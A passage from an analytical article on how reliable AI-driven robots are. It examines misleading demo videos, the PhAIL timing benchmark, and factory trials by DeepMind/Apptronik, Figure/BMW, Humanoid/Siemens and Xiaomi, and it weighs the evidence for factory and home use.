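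A robot's success may also depend partly on the setting. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) examine a robot from the University of California, Berkeley, that helps put up a simple IKEA shelf. It holds the planks in position, but a person does all the screwing, and the last plank has purpose-made handles. When Physical Intelligence's robot unlocked a door, it turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests to Rivière and Denain that the company had trained it on that very lock.

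Viewers can easily miss that footage has been sped up. The start-up SkildAI showed a robot putting earphones into their charging case, but the video's playback speed varies, so Rivière and Denain could only estimate that the robot was at least three times slower than a person. Remote control is harder to spot because the footage can look the same as footage of a robot working autonomously. A caption that reads "autonomous" helps if it covers the whole clip.

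Videos seldom show the resets between attempts, when somebody puts the mug back, smooths the towel or frees a stuck arm. If a robot spends a minute on a towel and a person then spends 30 seconds setting up the next one, the robot has saved very little work, even if its success rate is perfect.

In 2025 Figure published a better kind of demonstration, an hour of uncut video of a humanoid sorting parcels on a conveyor belt. The company claimed about 95% accuracy, and Rivière and Denain judged the robot roughly four times slower than an average worker. The video showed the robot sometimes struggling and then recovering, which a short clip would probably have left out.

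### What a fair test reports

A fair report of a robot test includes the number of attempts, counting abandoned ones, the time per task, and the mean time between failures. It also covers how often a person reset the scene or stepped in, and whether the places and objects were new to the robot. The benchmark on the low-cost arm counts an attempt as a success only if nobody intervened or corrected anything by hand.

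PhAIL, which Arkhangelskiy's company Positronic Robotics launched in spring 2026, goes further than most. An arm moves wooden spoons, towels, scissors or batteries from one bin to another, and the software times every item. The main result is a curve,

$$F(t) = P(T \le t)$$

which is the share of items that the robot has placed within $t$ seconds. An item that falls out of reach or triggers a safety stop counts as taking for ever. The curve therefore levels off below 1, and the gap at the top is the rate of hard failures.

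Such a curve shows how the ranking of policies can depend on the time limit, which a single number does not. Suppose that one policy places 80% of items within 10 seconds and fails on the rest, while another takes 40 seconds over each item and places 99%. The first scores higher with a 20-second limit, by 80% to zero, but the second scores higher with a 60-second limit, by 99% to 80%. Something similar happened in the real tests, where one of the four policies ranked third on average time but first on how often it beat a person's time for an item.

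The people in that comparison controlled the same arm remotely, so its clumsy gripper limited them as much as it limited the policies. The best of the four policies was still about seven times slower than the people. Arkhangelskiy fine-tuned each model with its standard recipe, and a more careful one might have narrowed the gap. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported that the company chose units per hour and mean time between failures because buyers of automation already judge machines that way.

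### What deployed robots have achieved

Google DeepMind ran its Mercedes-Benz trial on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) identifies the robot as Apollo 2, a humanoid from the American company Apptronik. The robot took jumbled metal brackets out of boxes and put them into trays in the order the approaching cars needed them. One Gemini model kept track of the sequence, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

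DeepMind did not disclose the task's duration, the number of attempts or the pace of the line, as 凤凰网 noted, and the press accounts give no count of human interventions. If the 96% came from 100 attempts, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 1% to 10%, but if it came from 5,000, the rate is close to 4%. It is also unclear whether a success meant placing one bracket or filling a whole tray. If it meant one bracket and a tray holds ten, only about two-thirds of the trays were filled correctly. The type of failure matters too, since a dropped bracket, which the robot might pick up again, is a much smaller problem than a wrong bracket that reaches a car.

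Abel (2026), in *Google DeepMind presenta Gemini Robotics 2.5*, writes that a human worker does this job with practically no errors, so a 4% failure rate is significant on a car production line. DeepMind presented the trial as a proof of concept, which fairly describes what it published.

BMW ran the longest of the factory trials. BMW Group says that Figure's earlier humanoid, Figure 02, worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday for ten months at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot lifted out sheet metal parts and positioned them for welding, supporting the production of more than 30,000 cars. That comes to about 2,100 hours of shifts, which is real evidence of endurance, but BMW does not give a failure rate or say how often staff had to help. The company is following the trial with a humanoid pilot in Germany, which is some evidence that the trial went well.

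Siemens published more about a trial at one of its sites, where a robot from the London company Humanoid picked up containers, carried them and set them down for human workers. The robot met all its targets by moving 60 containers an hour, running for more than eight hours and succeeding in over 90% of its attempts. At that pace, a success rate of just over 90% means almost six failures an hour, and Siemens doesn't say who dealt with them. The Next Web (2026) adds that the trial lasted two weeks in January 2026, in Erlangen, and used a wheeled version of the robot.

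Robots that pick and move goods in warehouses are already worth their cost. Based on interviews with roboticists, Rivière and Denain estimate that these robots succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. Examples include Amazon's Vulcan and Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads heavy boxes from containers after an employee moves the robot into place.

The published rates look different once the pace of work comes in:

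| Robot | Success rate | Pace | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid's robot at Siemens | Above 90% | 60 moves an hour | Over 10 minutes |
| Xiaomi's humanoid in its car factory, March | 90.2% | 76 seconds a cycle | 13 minutes |
| The same, a few months later | 98% | 76 seconds, if unchanged | 63 minutes |
| Warehouse picking robots | 99% to 99.9% | 400 an hour, if they match a person | 15 minutes to 2.5 hours |
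| Apollo 2 at Mercedes-Benz | 96% | Not published | Unknown |

Xiaomi's robot, at a 98% success rate, would run four times as long between failures as a warehouse robot at 99%, because it makes far fewer attempts per hour. Time between failures can therefore make a slow robot look reliable, so a fair test has to report speed as well.

There is much less evidence from homes. The report that the 1X Neo needs a remote operator for most tasks doesn't say how many hours the robot works alone or how often the operator takes over. Whether the business makes sense depends on both. One operator could look after up to twelve homes if each robot needs five minutes of help an hour, but only one or two if the robots need help with most of what they do.

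Physical Intelligence has tested its models in homes that were not in their training data, but its own staff ran the trials. Rivière and Denain reviewed six household tasks and found that folding laundry and tidying were closest to real use, because robots had done both fairly reliably in new homes and with new objects. For the other four, robots were unreliable at some part of the job or had done only fragments of it. No robot had attempted a complete recipe, even for pasta or a salad.

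### The factory and the home

A humanoid in a factory competes with conventional automation. Rivière and Denain argue that a purpose-built machine will beat a robot that has learned only one task, so a learned robot has to offer another advantage, such as switching to a new part without a new work cell. They also present the opposing argument that general-purpose robots could bring automation to small firms that can't justify a custom line.

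In *Skill count hides the reliability gap in robotics*, O'Shei (2026) argues that factories seldom need a robot with a long list of skills. Production managers want "thousands of consecutive cycles without an unhandled error or a manual reset" on one station. He says that a dropped bracket halts the station and backs up the whole line. That is right for a robot that fits parts to a moving car, but probably too strong for a job like the one at Mercedes-Benz if workers can fill trays ahead of time.

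Rivière and Denain think speed is the smaller problem because a robot can work 20 hours a day. Their own figures only partly support this. They estimate that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, so 20 hours of robot work equals between 2 and 7 hours of human work. Working through the night also doesn't help if a robot has 76 seconds for each car but needs 90.

Speed matters less in a home than in a factory. Rivière and Denain think a robot could be five times slower than a person without losing its value, provided that it works while its owner is out. They also think a robot that folded laundry and cleaned with better than 90% reliability would open up a large market, even at around $20,000. Arkhangelskiy points out in Positronic Robotics' *Is Physical AI Ready?* that laundry happens once a day, while a factory operation repeats hundreds of times a shift. A home robot that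 did ten jobs a day with 96% reliability would fail about once every two and a half days, and most people could live with an occasional badly folded shirt.

But homes are harder in two ways. They keep changing, so a success rate measured last month may no longer apply, and owners would not want to retrain the robot whenever they buy new pans or move the furniture. Mistakes can also hurt someone. A factory can fence a robot off, but a home robot works beside children, and a humanoid that folds laundry well is still dangerous if it falls. An average success rate does not separate dangerous failures, such as handing a knife to a toddler, from harmless ones, such as dropping a sock.

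Harmful mistakes have to be so rare that ordinary testing can't measure how often they happen. If a million homes each had a robot that did ten jobs a day, and one job in a million injured somebody, ten people would be hurt every day. By the rule of thumb above, showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million jobs without an injury. A thousand robots doing ten jobs a day each would need 300 days, and any change to the software would arguably mean starting the count again.

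Makers can reduce the risk without such a count. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), Gemini Robotics 2.5 can adjust its movements to avoid hazards, which raised the rate at which it finished tasks safely near people by 43%. The starting rate is unknown, so this could mean, for example, a rise from 50% to about 72% or from 20% to 29%, both of which would be too low for a home with a baby.

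Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, has nevertheless become more hopeful. Rachman and colleagues quote him as saying that three years ago he did not expect robots in daily life in his lifetime, that two years ago he thought it would take maybe ten years, and that he now thinks it will take five to ten.

### Whether practice carries over

The optimists have a good answer to much of this. A robot doesn't have to be reliable at everything from the start, because a company can put it on one job, record its failures, correct them and train it again. Xiaomi's nut-inserting humanoid is the clearest example. In March it succeeded 90.2% of the time in a three-hour run without help, which at its pace means about 14 failures in 142 cycles. Christa's *Humanoid Robotics Leap to 98 Percent Success Rate in Assembly* reports that it later reached 98%, one point below the level Xiaomi gives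 for people. Xiaomi's figure for people also suggests that factories tolerate more human error than critics of robots usually assume.

Xiaomi cut its failures almost fivefold in about four months. At that pace, it would need about five more months to get down to one failure in an eight-hour shift. It probably can't keep up that pace because, as Chris Paxton points out, a robot has fewer failures to learn from as it improves. Kanishka Rao, another robotics director at DeepMind, told TNW that robots still learn far less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes.

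The Mercedes-Benz trial also supports the optimists. Jeff Cardenas, who runs Apptronik, said that a few weeks of further training greatly improved the model's performance, and that it performed almost as well when it moved to the real line. Apptronik sells the robot, and DeepMind published no before-and-after figures for the brackets. Still, a few weeks is short compared with the months Google once spent teaching robots to grasp.

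The gain at one station doesn't make the robot reliable at another. DeepMind published results for the same model on other tasks, which 智东西 lists alongside those of an earlier baseline:

| Task | Baseline | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Serve pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging cup and put it on the table | 29% | 75% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
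| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

The improvement is large and broad, as the optimists predicted, but it is also very uneven, and the weak scores are mostly for household jobs. The 0% baseline for the dustpan is odd because DeepMind had reported 32% for Gemini Robotics 2 in July, so the two tests must have differed.

Experience with other tasks does seem to give a robot a head start on a new one. The Toyota Research Institute's pretrained model needed less data for each task, π0.7 roughly matched the specialists whose attempts it had learned from, and AMP1's model got better at tasks it had not yet tried by keeping notes on other tasks. In each case the robot learned a new job faster or began it at a higher level, but then had to practise it to become dependable.

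That suits a factory much better than a home. A robot needs about 1,000 attempts to produce 20 examples of a mistake that happens 2% of the time. Xiaomi's station makes that many attempts in under three shifts, whereas a household that does one load of laundry a day would need almost three years. A thousand homes with the same robot could make as many attempts in a day, but each would involve different laundry in a different home.
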